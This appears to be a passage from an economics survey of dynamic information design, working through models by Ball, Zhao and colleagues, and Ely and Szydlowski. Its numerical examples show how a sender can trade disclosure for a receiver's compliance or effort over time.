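### Why the bias outlasts full disclosure

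The receiver keeps adding a bias of 1 even when he knows the current state and the sender has nothing left to reveal at that moment, because his knowledge would soon be out of date if she stopped reporting. Without her reports, the variance of his belief would climb from zero back towards 4, and his average discounted loss would be σ²/(r − 2κ) = 1, which equals his loss from a permanent bias of 1.

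She would do worse if she instead stayed silent for a while to build up new uncertainty. Once he is fully informed, he will obey only if his average loss from then on, from bias and imprecision together, is at most 1. Imprecision would count toward that limit and hurt her as well, so she keeps him fully informed and asks for as much bias as the limit allows. She also keeps the bias constant. If she asked for a bias of √2 half the time and none the other half, his average loss would still be 1, but hers would be about 5.8 instead of 4.

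The permanent bias doesn't depend on β, as long as β is above the threshold. A sender who wants a larger bias gets one during the transition but ends up with the same permanent bias. Volatility does affect the permanent bias. If σ falls from 2 to 1 in the example and the receiver starts with enough uncertainty, the bias follows the same path at first, but it goes on falling for 0.45 units of time and ends at 0.5. The opening variance rises from 3.13 to 4.35, because the sender has to rely more on information she hasn't yet disclosed, and her average loss also rises to 4.35.

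In the limit σ = 0, no new randomness enters the state, so the receiver could predict its whole future from one exact report. The stationary phase disappears, and bias and variance both shrink exponentially without reaching zero. With the example's other numbers and a large enough starting variance, the bias is 3e^(−4t) and the variance is 4/7 of the bias squared. The sender never tells the receiver everything, because a very small bias barely hurts him (his loss depends on its square) while she still gains from each bit of it. She therefore always prefers to hold back a little precision, which she can use to reward him for accepting the bias.

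### Several states at once

Ball extends the model to a sender who knows several independent states, such as an organisation's main unit, which follows two situations relevant to another unit. The receiver chooses an action for each state, and the sender wants each action biased in a particular way. She could apply the one-state policy to each state separately, but she usually does better by linking them, because the receiver can then lose information about all of them after a single refusal.

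When the states are linked, the sender can use information about one state to get the receiver to accept bias in another. A unit of variance harms the sender equally in every state, but removing it is worth 1/(r − 2κᵢ) to the receiver, which is larger for more persistent states (those with a higher κᵢ). The sender therefore reveals information about the least persistent states first and keeps information about the most persistent state for later. She always divides the total bias among the actions in proportion to how much she wants in each, but these amounts don't affect the order of disclosure.

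Ball's example has three states with κ equal to −0.75, −0.25 and 0.25, and r is 3, so the prices of bias are 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Each state has a volatility of 2, and the bias the sender wants has a total size of 5 (the square root of the sum of the squares). If the receiver were uncertain enough about the third state, the sender would reveal the other two immediately and reward him only with information about the third. His initial variance for the third state is only 4, which is too low, so she also has to hold back some information about the second.

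At time 0 she reveals the first state completely and the second in part. In the first stage she reveals the rest of the second state and nothing about the third. By Ball's equations, this stage ends at about 0.04 units of time. In the second stage, which lasts until about 0.37, she gradually reveals the third state. The total bias falls from 5 to about 1.9 over the two stages, at the rate 3.5 in the first and 2.5 in the second. After that, the receiver knows all three states and the bias stays constant.

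### Apprentices and their masters

Employers who train people face a similar problem. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) models a master who can pass on her knowledge instantly and at no cost, but whose apprentice has no money to buy it and may leave at any time with what he has learnt. In exchange for the knowledge, he works for little or nothing and for longer hours than would be efficient.

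Here v(X) is what he could earn per unit of time on his own with knowledge X, and c(q) is his cost of effort q. He stays as long as v(X) grows at the rate r[v(X) + c(q)]. Like Ball's receiver, he gets exactly his outside option throughout. A beginner who knows very little gets a gift of knowledge on the first day, much as Ball's sender makes an opening disclosure to a very uncertain receiver.

Overwork declines during the apprenticeship for the same reason that Ball's bias does. If the master asks for more effort at some later date, the apprentice is more tempted to leave at every date before it. She then has to teach him more slowly, which makes him less productive in the meantime. In the simplest case, he is overworked only at menial tasks, whose productivity doesn't depend on knowledge, and the apprenticeship lasts exactly 1/r years, where r is the interest rate. At 5 percent, that is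 20 years. Halfway through, unless he is already working the maximum possible hours, his last hour of work produces half of what would compensate him for it. By graduation, it produces the full amount.

Some of the evidence in the paper fits this pattern better than the rest. Fudenberg and Rayo cite figures for surgical residents in the United States, who spent about 100 hours a week in hospital in their first year and 95 as chief residents, with some 20 hours going on menial tasks. That is a decline, but a small one. Fewer than a quarter of fully trained doctors work more than 60 hours a week, so most of the fall seems to come at graduation, whereas the model has overwork disappear gradually before it. (The two sets of figures come from different decades.)

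The two models also end differently. An apprentice's knowledge doesn't go out of date, so he leaves once he has learned everything, while Ball's receiver always needs the next report. The endings differ even when the state never moves. With σ = κ = 0, variance in Ball's model can only fall, just as the master's untaught knowledge can only shrink, but the master finishes teaching in finite time and Ball's sender never reveals everything. Ball attributes this to payoffs in his model not being transferable. By graduation, the master gains no more from what she takes from the apprentice than he loses by giving it, while Ball's sender still gains far more from a small bias in the receiver's decisions than the receiver loses.

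Some senders can use both information and money. Luo gives the example of Uber, which can vary what drivers see about a trip and what they earn. He proves that for any payoffs, discount rate and Markov state, such a sender has an optimal contract in which she pays only after she has committed to reveal the state in every later contingency. He compares this to apprenticeships, where training comes first and wages later.

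### If the receiver can learn without the sender

The assumption that the receiver doesn't see his own payoffs is essential. If he could watch them over time, he could track the state himself, so the sender couldn't punish him by going silent, and he would refuse any bias. Ball argues that in his applications a receiver could plausibly suffer from his mistakes without learning the truth from them, and that the same forces should operate as long as the sender still knows something the receiver doesn't.

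We can calculate how much advantage she needs for the stationary phase. Suppose the state becomes public after a lag L, whether or not she reports it. If the receiver refuses, he is never more than L out of date, and his average loss is σ²/(r − 2κ) × (1 − e^(−(r − 2κ)L)). In the example, a sender who keeps him fully informed can ask for a permanent bias of 0.93 if the lag is 0.5, 0.57 if it is 0.1, and 0.20 if it is 0.01. An editor who could confirm a leak elsewhere within days would have only a little reason to please the source.

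### How much commitment the sender needs

Ball assumes that the sender commits to her entire policy at the start, but shows that much less commitment is enough when β is at least σ/√(r − 2κ). If time is divided into short periods, the sender only has to commit at the start of each period to the signal that will follow the receiver's next action. If he does not take the action she wants, she stays silent for one period and then returns to whatever policy is best for her given his current beliefs. That policy gives him exactly his reservation value, which is what he would get if she never spoke again, so one period of silence deters him as well as permanent silence does.

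In the example, suppose he refuses during the stationary phase and she is silent for 0.01 units of time. His variance rises to about 0.04. Her best policy from that point is to go back to a late stage of the transition, so she doesn't bring him up to date for free. She asks for a bias of about 1.2 and lets it fall to 1 over the next 0.05 units of time. Most of his loss from refusing comes from this renewed demand, which she would want to make anyway.

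This argument fails when β is below the threshold. With β = 0.5, the receiver loses 0.25 by obeying and would lose 1 if the sender cut him off forever, so obeying leaves him above his reservation value. After one silent period, the sender's best policy would be to inform him fully again and ask for only 0.5. His gain from refusing is proportional to the length of the period, while his loss from a brief silence is proportional to the square of that length, so he would refuse when periods are short. The sender therefore needs long-run commitment only when she wants a small bias.

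Fudenberg and Rayo reach a similar conclusion about the master. Her best contract is one she would never later want to change, so it is enough that she can commit at the start of each period to teach the apprentice something at the end of it in return for the agreed effort. Weaker commitment can do more damage in problems where the receiver acts only once, by stopping. Tang and Subramanian's *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* assumes this weaker commitment, with a long-lived sender who commits turn by turn and a receiver whose actions also change the state.

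A sender might also get commitment from a device. In *Continuous-time persuasion by filtering*, Aïd, Bonesini and colleagues (2024) study a sender who designs a measuring instrument once and can't change it afterwards, such as an electricity producer who chooses how accurate a smart meter will be. The receiver is the consumer, who looks ahead and can influence the state, which is his own consumption. Ball's obedience constraint would have no purpose if the receiver didn't look ahead, but the paper groups Ball's model with those that have a short-sighted receiver.

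The meter makes the sender's commitment certain, but it reports in the same way whatever the consumer does, so the sender can't use it to reward him. Aïd and colleagues find that a more accurate meter makes consumption less variable but doesn't change its average. Ball's sender would face the same limit if she couldn't see the receiver's actions.

Ball's sender needs commitment within each period, since the receiver has to believe what each report says. Repetition may provide some of this commitment. In Jain's model of advice without feedback, the receiver can check over a long relationship whether each message comes up as often as it should. The sender can then lie only in ways that leave those frequencies unchanged, for instance by exchanging high and low reports. With Ball's payoffs, such exchanges would hurt the sender, because they would leave the receiver's average action unchanged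 but weaken its match with the state, which she values as much as he does. Jain's theorem concerns patient players and a Markov chain and doesn't directly cover Ball's game, but it suggests that honest reports of the state are easier to sustain in that game than the prosecutor's mixture of true and false reports.

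## Keeping a receiver on one action when the state never changes

Ball's sender wants an accurate receiver, but some advisers gain nothing from a well-informed client. Zhao and colleagues analyse this kind of relationship. Suppose a consultant wants a company to keep its current strategy, and she knows which of two alternatives would suit it better. Once the company also knows this, it will switch. Here the guiding effect mostly works against the consultant, and she discloses information because she has no other way to reward the company.

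The state is either ω₀ or ω₁ and never changes. In each period the sender sends a signal, and the receiver then picks one of a finite number of actions. The action a* gives the sender a positive payoff, and all the others give her zero. As in Ball's model, the sender sees the receiver's actions and commits to a policy for the whole relationship, the receiver learns only from her signals, and payoffs are discounted averages. Both players have the discount factor δ.

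### Trading information for compliance

The article's main example has three actions. The receiver's payoffs are as follows, and the sender gets 1 from a* in either state.

| State | a₀ | a₁ | a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω₀ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| ω₁ | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |

The receiver initially assigns probability 1/3 to state ω₁, and δ is 1/2, so today's payoff has the same weight as all future payoffs combined. When he assigns probability p to ω₁, action a₀ gives him an expected payoff of 1 − p and a₁ gives him 2p. His best payoff without help, m(p), is the larger of the two. It is lowest at p = 1/3, where both actions give 2/3. Action a* always gives him 1/2, so it is never his best action, and the static persuasion policy earns the sender nothing.

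She can do better by making disclosure conditional on his playing a*. A receiver who knows the state gets 1 in ω₀ and 2 in ω₁, so his expected payoff with full information is M(p) = 1 + p, which is 4/3 at the start. Suppose she promises to reveal the state after two periods of a*. He then expects 3/8 from those two periods and 1/4 × 4/3 = 1/3 from all later ones, about 0.708 in total. If he refuses, she stays silent and he gets 0.667, so he complies. Three periods of a* would give him only 0.604, so she can ask for at most two. Her payoff is then 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

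This policy rewards him slightly more than necessary, because she can't ask him to comply for a fraction of a period. She can avoid this by revealing the state with probability 1/4 after each compliant period and otherwise saying nothing. Her payoff V then satisfies V = 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 × V, so V = 4/5, the same as she would get from about 2.32 periods of certain compliance. In continuous time she could reveal the state after exactly that delay, and the two policies would be equally good.

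### Belief and promised value

To find the best policy, Zhao and colleagues describe each point in the relationship by two numbers. The receiver's belief p determines what he can get without help and how much the sender still has to tell him. The promised value w is the payoff she owes him from now on. It lies between m(p), the payoff he can always get alone, and M(p), the payoff he gets if he knows everything.

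Let V(p, w) be the most she can earn from that point. She chooses the probability λₛ of each signal s, the belief pₛ it leads to, the action aₛ she recommends and the new promise wₛ. With u for the receiver's payoff and v for hers, she maximises

Σ λₛ[(1 − δ)v(aₛ, pₛ) + δV(pₛ, wₛ)]

under three constraints:

| Constraint | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | (1 − δ)u(aₛ, pₛ) + δwₛ ≥ m(pₛ) after every signal | Following the recommendation is worth at least as much as refusing and hearing nothing more |
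| Promise-keeping | Σ λₛ[(1 − δ)u(aₛ, pₛ) + δwₛ] ≥ w | Averaged over the signals, he gets at least what she owes him |
| Average beliefs | Σ λₛpₛ = p | Her signals can't move his belief in a predictable direction |

Economists have long used promised value to solve contracts in which one party pays another over time. A sender who rewards the receiver with information has to track the receiver's belief as well as the promised value, because each disclosure changes that belief. According to Zhao and colleagues, Ely had already posed almost the same problem in a 2015 draft of his email paper but did not solve it.

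In the solution, the sender never asks for a* again once the receiver stops playing it, because any information that could get her a* tomorrow would be better used today. After he stops, her payoff is zero whatever he knows, so she loses nothing by telling him the state. Doing so also makes her earlier promises as valuable as possible. While he is still playing a*, she promises him just enough to make him indifferent between obeying and refusing. She therefore needs at most three messages, one asking for a*, one revealing ω₀ and one revealing ω₁.

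### The optimal policy, period by period

In the example, the sender reveals nothing about the state in the first period and recommends a*. If the receiver refuses, he gets 2/3. If he obeys, he gets 1/2 in the first period and the promised value w afterwards, each with weight 1/2. He is indifferent if 1/4 + w/2 = 2/3, so the sender has to promise him w = 5/6.

At the start of the second period his belief is still 1/3, and she has to keep her promise. If the state is ω₁, she tells him so with probability 1/4; otherwise she asks for a* again. She therefore reveals ω₁ with overall probability 1/12, and when she doesn't, his belief in it falls to 3/11. His average belief is still 1/12 × 1 + 11/12 × 3/11 = 1/3. If he learns that the state is ω₁, he gets 2 from then on, and at a belief of 3/11 he gets m(3/11) = 8/11. His expected payoff is 1/12 × 2 + 11/12 × 8/11 = 5/6, which is what she promised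 him.

The same two calculations give the rest of the path.

| Period | Belief in ω₁ when he plays a* | Probability that he plays a* | Value promised for the future | What she reveals at the start of the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/6 | ω₁ with probability 1/12 |
| 2 | 3/11 | 11/12 | 21/22 | ω₁ with probability 5/44 |
| 3 | 7/39 | 13/16 | 89/78 | ω₁ with probability 25/156, ω₀ with probability 113/156 |
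| 4 | 1/6 | 3/32 | 7/6 | The state, for certain |

After the third period, the sender can no longer reward the receiver by revealing only ω₁. Whenever she didn't reveal it, his belief would fall below 1/6, and at such beliefs he won't play a* even if she promises to tell him everything in the next period. She therefore usually reveals the state, but with probability 18/156 his belief is exactly 1/6 and he plays a* for one last period.

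The four periods have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so her payoff is 1/2 + 11/48 + 13/128 + 3/512 = 1285/1536, or about 0.837. The published article gives three as the maximum number of compliant periods in this example, but its own path has four, which matches the 2021 draft.

### Why she reveals the state in which compliance costs him most

The sender could pay the 5/6 she owes in the second period in other ways.

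| What she sometimes reveals | Probability that he learns the state and leaves a* | His belief in ω₁ if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Either state | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only ω₀ | 1/6 | 2/5 |
| Only ω₁ | 1/12 | 3/11 |

News of ω₁ is the most valuable to him, so she can reward him while revealing it only rarely. But this doesn't leave her with more to offer later, because in all three cases her remaining information is worth 1/2 to him on average, down from 2/3 at the start. Zhao and colleagues stress in their draft that creating information value is irreversible, since she can't give him the same value again later.

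Her gain comes from the belief he holds while he plays a*. Let λ be the discounted share of time he spends on a*, and p* his average belief in ω₁ during that time. For the rest of the time he knows the state. His payoff is therefore M(p₀), where p₀ is his initial belief, minus λ[M(p*) − u(a*, p*)]. If c is the surplus he gets above m(p₀), then

λ[M(p*) − u(a*, p*)] = M(p₀) − m(p₀) − c.

The right side is the value of full information to the receiver, less any surplus the sender leaves him. She can use this amount to make up for what he loses by playing a*, which is the left side. In the example, playing a* instead of his best action lowers his payoff by 1/2 in ω₀ and 3/2 in ω₁, so the equation becomes λ(1/2 + p*) = 2/3 − c, where λ is also the sender's payoff. She wants to leave him no surplus and for as much of his compliance as possible to happen in ω₀, where he loses less.

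| Policy | Average belief in ω₁ during a* (p*) | Receiver's surplus (c) | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure after two compliant periods | 0.333 | 0.042 | 0.750 |
| Full disclosure with probability 1/4 after each compliant period | 0.333 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Optimal policy | 0.297 | 0 | 0.837 |
| Best policy if he could bind himself at the start | 0.250 | 0 | 0.889 |

(The article prints 0.197 for the average belief under the optimal policy, but its own formula gives 0.297.)

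The last row of the table shows what she loses because he is free to refuse in any period. If he could bind himself, she would have him play a* all the time in ω₀ and two thirds of the time in ω₁. Without such a commitment, her silence about ω₁ makes a₀ more tempting, because it makes him more confident that the state is ω₀. His immediate loss from playing a* instead of his best alternative rises from 1/6 in the first period to 1/3 in the fourth. She can shift compliance towards ω₀, where he loses less by playing a*, only as fast as her promises can make up for this growing loss.

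A higher δ makes promises worth more to the receiver and lets the sender reward him in smaller steps. As δ approaches 1, her payoff in the example rises to 31/36, or about 0.861. The best random full-disclosure policy still gives her only 4/5, because it leaves his belief at 1/3 for as long as he plays a*.

If playing a* lowers the receiver's payoff by the same amount in both states, the sender has no reason to prefer that he hold one belief over another. Suppose a₁ gave him a payoff of 1 in ω₁ instead of 2. Playing a* would then lower his payoff by 1/2 in each state, compared with what he would get if he knew the state, and full information would be worth 1/3 to him at the start. Her payoff could not exceed (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, whatever he believed along the way. She gets 2/3 by revealing the state with probability 1/2 after each period in which he plays a*, so random full disclosure is optimal.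 In general, the result depends on his loss relative to her benefit, so with the original payoffs random full disclosure would also be optimal if a* were worth three times as much to her in ω₁ as in ω₀.

### Disclosure before any compliance

With a prior of 1/3, the sender tells the receiver nothing until he plays a*, but with other priors she starts by giving him some information.

If the receiver's belief in ω₁ is below 1/6, no promise will make him play a*. Suppose his belief is 0.1. The sender reveals ω₀ with probability 0.4 and otherwise raises his belief to 1/6, where he plays a* once in return for full disclosure in the next period. This gives her a payoff of 1/2 with probability 0.6, so her expected payoff is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3.

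She also discloses first when his belief is between 1/3 and 1/2, even though promises alone would work there. At a belief of 0.4, asking for a* immediately and rewarding him afterwards would give her about 0.716. She does better by revealing ω₁ with probability 0.1 and otherwise starting from a belief of 1/3, which gives her 0.9 × 0.837, or about 0.753. She loses him completely one time in ten, but the rest of the time he needs less reward to comply. When the hidden fact is the length of a task, by contrast, the sender discloses early only if promises alone can't get the receiver to start.

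In this example the early signal leaves the receiver no surplus, although Zhao and colleagues describe such early disclosures as leaving him one. At a belief of 0.4 he would choose a₁ and expect 0.8. The signal either confirms ω₁ or leaves him indifferent between a₀ and a₁, so it never gives him a strict reason to change his choice, and he still expects 0.8. The prosecutor's investigation has no value to the judge for the same reason. With a larger set of actions, the early signal could help the receiver choose. The sender would then have to weigh the surplus she gave him against how much easier it would be to get him to comply later.

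### When he learns the state, and when he plays a* forever

If a* isn't the receiver's best action at any belief, he learns the state for certain within a fixed number of periods. He gives up at least some minimum payoff (1/6 in the example) each period he plays a*, and the sender can compensate him only with information, whose total value is limited. A higher δ lets her spread that value over more periods, and the number of periods grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Unlike Ball's sender, she can't prolong the arrangement by asking for less and less, because the receiver either plays a* or doesn't.

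The outcome can be different if a* is the receiver's best action at some beliefs. Suppose a* gives him a payoff of 3/4 instead of 1/2. It is then his best action whenever his belief in ω₁ is between 1/4 and 3/8. If he starts in that range, the sender says nothing and he plays a* forever.

If the receiver initially believes the state is ω₁ with probability 0.45, he plays a* in the first period in exchange for information. The sender then reveals ω₁ with probability 0.24. Otherwise his belief drops to about 0.28, where a* is best for him even without further information, so she stops disclosing and he keeps playing a* forever. Her payoff is 0.88. In other cases his belief approaches the range where a* is best for him but never reaches it, and she keeps disclosing smaller and smaller amounts.

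The static persuasion policy also earns 0.88 from this starting point. It reveals ω₁ with probability 0.12 at the start and otherwise lowers the receiver's belief to 3/8. According to the 2021 draft, static persuasion is optimal at such priors if the receiver would choose the same alternative to a* at every belief above the range. That condition holds here, since he would choose a₁ at all of those beliefs.

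A receiver who starts below the range, at a belief of 0.2, slightly prefers a₀ to a*. A static persuader would reveal ω₀ with probability 0.2 and otherwise raise his belief to 1/4, for a payoff of 0.8. But making a* attractive this way means raising his belief in ω₁, the state in which he loses more by playing a*. Random full disclosure keeps his belief at 0.2 until the state is disclosed and earns about 0.89. The optimal policy lowers his belief over time and earns about 0.93 when δ is 1/2. Under that policy he eventually learns the state for certain, even though she could have persuaded him to play a* forever with high probability.

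### Why two actions leave nothing to gain from promises

If a* has only one alternative, b, static persuasion is already optimal, however patient the two players are. The argument generalises the one about the prosecutor who faces the same judge in a long run of cases. Under any policy, let p* be the receiver's average belief while he plays a*, and p′ his average belief while he plays b. His total payoff must be at least what he would get from always playing b:

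λu(a*, p*) + (1 − λ)u(b, p′) ≥ λu(b, p*) + (1 − λ)u(b, p′).

The terms for the time the receiver spends on b cancel, leaving u(a*, p*) ≥ u(b, p*). So a* must be at least as good for him as b at p*, his average belief when he plays a*. The sender could therefore get the same payoff by sending one signal at the start that recommends a* with probability λ and gives him the belief p* when it does. He would obey this signal forever without any promise.

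A second alternative changes this, because a receiver who leaves a* then has to choose between a₀ and a₁. The sender can reward him for taking a* by telling him which one is right. In the main example, this reward gets him to take a* even though he doesn't find it best at any belief.

By the two-action result, promises can't beat a one-off signal, but they can sometimes match it. In the draft's second example, the receiver gets 1 for matching his action to the state and 0 otherwise, and the sender always wants the action that is right in ω₀. Suppose the receiver thinks ω₁ has probability 0.6. Static persuasion reveals ω₁ with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves him indifferent, so the sender gets 0.8. With δ = 1/2, she can instead ask for her action in the first period and reveal ω₁ with probability 0.4 in the second. He then complies for certain in the first period and with probability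 0.6 in every later one, so her payoff is 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.8 again. The extra disclosure lowers later compliance by just enough to cancel her first-period gain.

The argument relies on the receiver facing the same choice with the same payoffs in every period. It doesn't apply to a long task that pays only on completion, where he chooses between continuing to work and quitting for good.

### Paying in instalments without full commitment

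The policy needs less commitment than Zhao and colleagues formally assume. They point out in their draft that the receiver only needs to see which test the sender runs on the state, even if nothing binds her to run the one she promised. If she runs a different one, he can respond by never playing a* again. This threat is credible when a* isn't already his best action, because she has no reason to inform a receiver who will never comply, and he has no reason to comply if he expects no more information. She gains nothing from the last instalment, full disclosure after the fourth period, but she wouldn't gain from withholding it either, because he would not play a* again.

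Gradually releasing information as a reward also has a precedent in which the receiver pays with money. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, study a job candidate who can prove her competence to a firm but may not be paid once she does. They show when she should give some of the proof away at the start and sell the rest in small pieces. Even then, she captures only part of the information's value unless a third party helps. By contrast, in the main example, a sender who can commit leaves the receiver no surplus.

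Rewarding a receiver gradually with information also requires enough periods. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (2024) considers a sender who has only two periods to keep a receiver away from an option that may turn out to be good. If the receiver is pessimistic enough about the option, she tells him nothing and he avoids it in both periods. Otherwise, if she can make disclosure depend on his actions, she reveals the truth only in the second period, as a reward for avoiding the option in the first. Earlier disclosure would only help him decide when to choose the option against her wishes.

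## Motivating work on a task of unknown difficulty

Even with only two actions, promises can help the sender if the receiver is a worker who either continues or quits, because the choice he faces changes as he works. The work he has already done is sunk, so a task that wasn't worth starting can become worth finishing. A sender who knows how long the task is can exploit this by not telling the worker that it is long until he is close enough to the end to want to finish it.

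Ely and Szydlowski (2020), in *Moving the goalposts*, build a model around this idea. The difficulty of the task is the length of time the receiver has to work on it. This length is fixed from the start, and the sender knows it. The receiver bears a cost while he works and can quit for good at any moment. He gets a fixed reward if he has worked long enough by then, and nothing otherwise. The sender wants him to work for as long as possible. She can't pay him, but she can commit to an information policy.

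The receiver knows how long he has worked and which task lengths are possible, but he doesn't know the true length, so he can't tell whether he has finished unless the sender tells him. A doctoral student may be in this position if only his supervisor knows how much research the examiners will demand. Liu (2021) points out in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* that the sender can keep the receiver working on a task that she knows is already complete.

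Ely and Szydlowski's solution is easiest to see when the task has two possible lengths and the receiver would choose to do the easy task but not the hard one. If he is too pessimistic to start, the sender sometimes reveals at the outset that a hard task is hard, so that hearing nothing makes him more optimistic. If the task is hard and she has not revealed this at the outset, she waits to tell him until the reward is worth the remaining work, and he then finishes a task he would have refused at the start. If he is optimistic enough to begin with, she skips the initial disclosure and relies on the promise of later news.

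### A small example

The following example simplifies the model. There is no discounting, and for now the receiver can see when the task is complete. The reward is 4 and each period of work costs him 1. An easy task takes 2 periods and a hard one takes 5, so he gains 2 from an easy task and loses 1 on a hard one. The task is easy with probability 1/4.

If the sender says nothing, the receiver doesn't start, because on average seeing the task through would give him 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.25, and quitting after two periods if it wasn't finished would give him −1. If she tells him the difficulty at the start, he works only if the task is easy, so the expected amount of work is 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 periods.

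Now suppose she tells him the task is hard in one third of hard cases and otherwise says nothing. Out of 12 tasks, 3 are easy and 9 are hard. She tells him that 3 of the hard tasks are hard, and he refuses them. Of the other 9 tasks, 3 are easy, so when she says nothing, his belief that the task is easy rises to 1/3. Starting now gives him 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, which is just enough for him to start. If he isn't done after two periods, he continues, because he has only 3 periods left and the reward is 4. He works 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 36 periods on the 12 tasks, or an average of 3 per task, six times as much as under full disclosure.

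She can't do better than this. The receiver's expected payoff is 4 times the probability that he finishes, minus the expected number of periods he works. Rearranged, this gives

expected work = 4 × (probability of finishing) − (receiver's payoff).

The sender therefore wants him to finish as often as possible while keeping his net payoff as low as possible. Easy tasks give him an average net payoff of 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, and each hard task he finishes reduces his payoff by 1, so the probability that the task is hard and he finishes it can be at most 0.5. At that limit, he finishes with probability 1/4 + 0.5 = 0.75, and the expected work is 3.

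In this version the sender speaks only once, because the receiver finds out for himself after two periods whether the task is hard. If he can't see whether he has finished, she has to tell him. Otherwise a belief of 1/3 isn't enough to get him to start, because stopping after 2 periods would give him 4/3 − 2 = −0.67 and working 5 periods whatever the difficulty would give him −1. If she could speak only at the start, she would have to raise his belief to 1/2. He would then work for 2 periods and stop, and expected work would fall from 3 periods to 1.

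She can tell him that the task is hard after one period instead of waiting for two. A hard task then has 4 periods of work left, which is exactly what the reward is worth, so he will finish it. If she told him any earlier, he would quit.

### Hiding that the work is done

When the receiver believes the task is easy with probability 1/4, the sender gains nothing from hiding completion, because his payoff is already zero. A more optimistic receiver has a positive payoff that she can extract. Suppose the probability of an easy task is 1/2. If the receiver can see when he is done, he starts without any disclosure and works 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 periods on average, which leaves him a payoff of 0.5.

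If he can't see it, she can stay silent for three periods and then tell him the truth. He works 3 periods on an easy task and 5 on a hard one, or 4 on average, so his expected payoff is zero. The critical moment comes after two periods, when he could stop and hope that the task was easy, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 = 2. If he keeps working until she tells him, he gets 3 from an easy task and 1 from a hard one, counting only the work still to come, which also averages 2. He works the extra period on an easy task because he may need to know that the task is hard.

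Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, calls this kind of policy "leading on". The table gives the expected work for several starting beliefs.

| Chance that the task is easy | Full disclosure at the start | Best policy if he sees completion | Best policy if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

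Very optimistic receivers work less, partly because their tasks are more often easy and partly because they can get more by ignoring the sender. If the receiver believes the task is easy with probability 0.8, he could ignore the sender, work for 2 periods and stop, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 4 − 2 = 1.2. The sender has to give him at least that much.

### Longer tasks and more than two lengths

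If the hard task takes 8 periods instead of 5, a receiver who learns after two periods that he isn't done still has 6 left. He would quit, since the reward is worth only 4 periods of work. With only two possible lengths, the sender can't prevent this by hiding from the receiver whether he has finished. If the task was easy, he can stop after two periods and collect the reward, so he gains nothing by continuing. If it is hard, finishing takes 6 more periods, which is more work than the reward is worth. He therefore stops whatever he believes, and no policy gets him to finish a hard task of more than 6 periods. The sender can only get him to spend two periods on some hard tasks that he won't finish.

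A task of intermediate length changes this. Suppose the task takes 2, 5 or 8 periods with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the receiver can again see completion. He is willing to start without any disclosure. If he isn't done after two periods, continuing would gain him 1 if the task takes 5 periods and lose him 2 if it takes 8. The two lengths are equally likely, so he would quit.

The sender can prevent this if, at that moment, she reveals an 8-period task half the time. When she says nothing, the chance that he has a 5-period task is now 2/3. His expected payoff from continuing is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, so he continues. For the next two periods she must hide how much is left, because he would quit if he learned that he had an 8-period task with more than 4 periods remaining. By the end of the fifth period he knows the truth, but even an 8-period task then has only 3 periods left, so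 he finishes it.

| When she tells him about 8-period tasks | Expected work |
|---|---|
| Half of them at the start, the rest only when 4 periods or fewer remain | 3.0 |
| Half of them after period 2, the rest only when 4 periods or fewer remain | 3.2 |
| All of them after period 2 | 2.6 |

He therefore works through the early part of an 8-period task because he hopes it is a 5-period one. When there are more possible lengths, the sender can also choose which tasks to reveal. Each task he finishes adds 4 to the total work she can ask for, whatever its length, but an 8-period task leaves him with a net loss of 4 and a 5-period task with a net loss of only 1. If she has to reveal some tasks before he starts, she should therefore begin with the longest.

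### The temptation to move the goalposts again

All this requires the sender to keep her promise about when she will speak. Take the first example again, with a belief of 1/3 after the initial disclosure and completion hidden, and suppose she has promised to tell the receiver the truth after two periods. Once he has worked for one period, she would rather tell him after four periods in total. He would go along with the change because he would do no better by stopping after the second period. From that point, stopping then would give him 1/3 × 4 − 1 = 1/3, and waiting for the later news would also give him 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. His expected remaining work would rise from 3 periods to 3.67. But a receiver who foresaw this change would never start, because he would work 4.67 periods on average for a reward of 4.

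She can avoid the problem in the example by promising to tell him the truth after the first period instead of the second. At that point a hard task is just worth finishing, so he finishes it. Once she has told him, she has no information left to withhold, so she only has to commit one period ahead.

If time is continuous, the sender could change her mind at any point during that first period, so the receiver can't rely on a single announcement at the end of it either. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, solve this by releasing the information gradually. They describe Ely and Szydlowski's original policy as "teleporting" the goalposts, because the receiver's belief jumps, and they replace it with one that moves the goalposts by inches. The receiver stops at the same times under both policies. Under the gradual one, the sender restrains herself by giving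 out information early, so that he always knows enough to have a good alternative to waiting, which keeps her from asking for more.

### When nobody knows how hard the task is

The founders of a technology company usually don't know how long their product will take to develop. Senkov studies a startup that controls what an investor learns about its progress. The startup is the sender and wants funding for as long as possible. Its project has two stages, each of which takes a random time to complete, and the investor benefits only if both are finished before a final deadline.

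The startup has no private information at the beginning, so it can't disclose anything then to make the investor more optimistic. It can only promise to report what it finds out. The investor can then stop paying once he learns that the project is complete, or give up on a project that will probably fail if he learns late on that the first stage still isn't done.

For example, suppose each stage takes a year on average, the deadline is two years away, and funding costs 1 per year. The chance of finishing both stages in time is about 0.59. If the startup reports only completion, and does so immediately, the investor pays for 1.46 years on average. He is therefore willing to start funding if the finished project is worth at least 1.46/0.59, or about 2.46.

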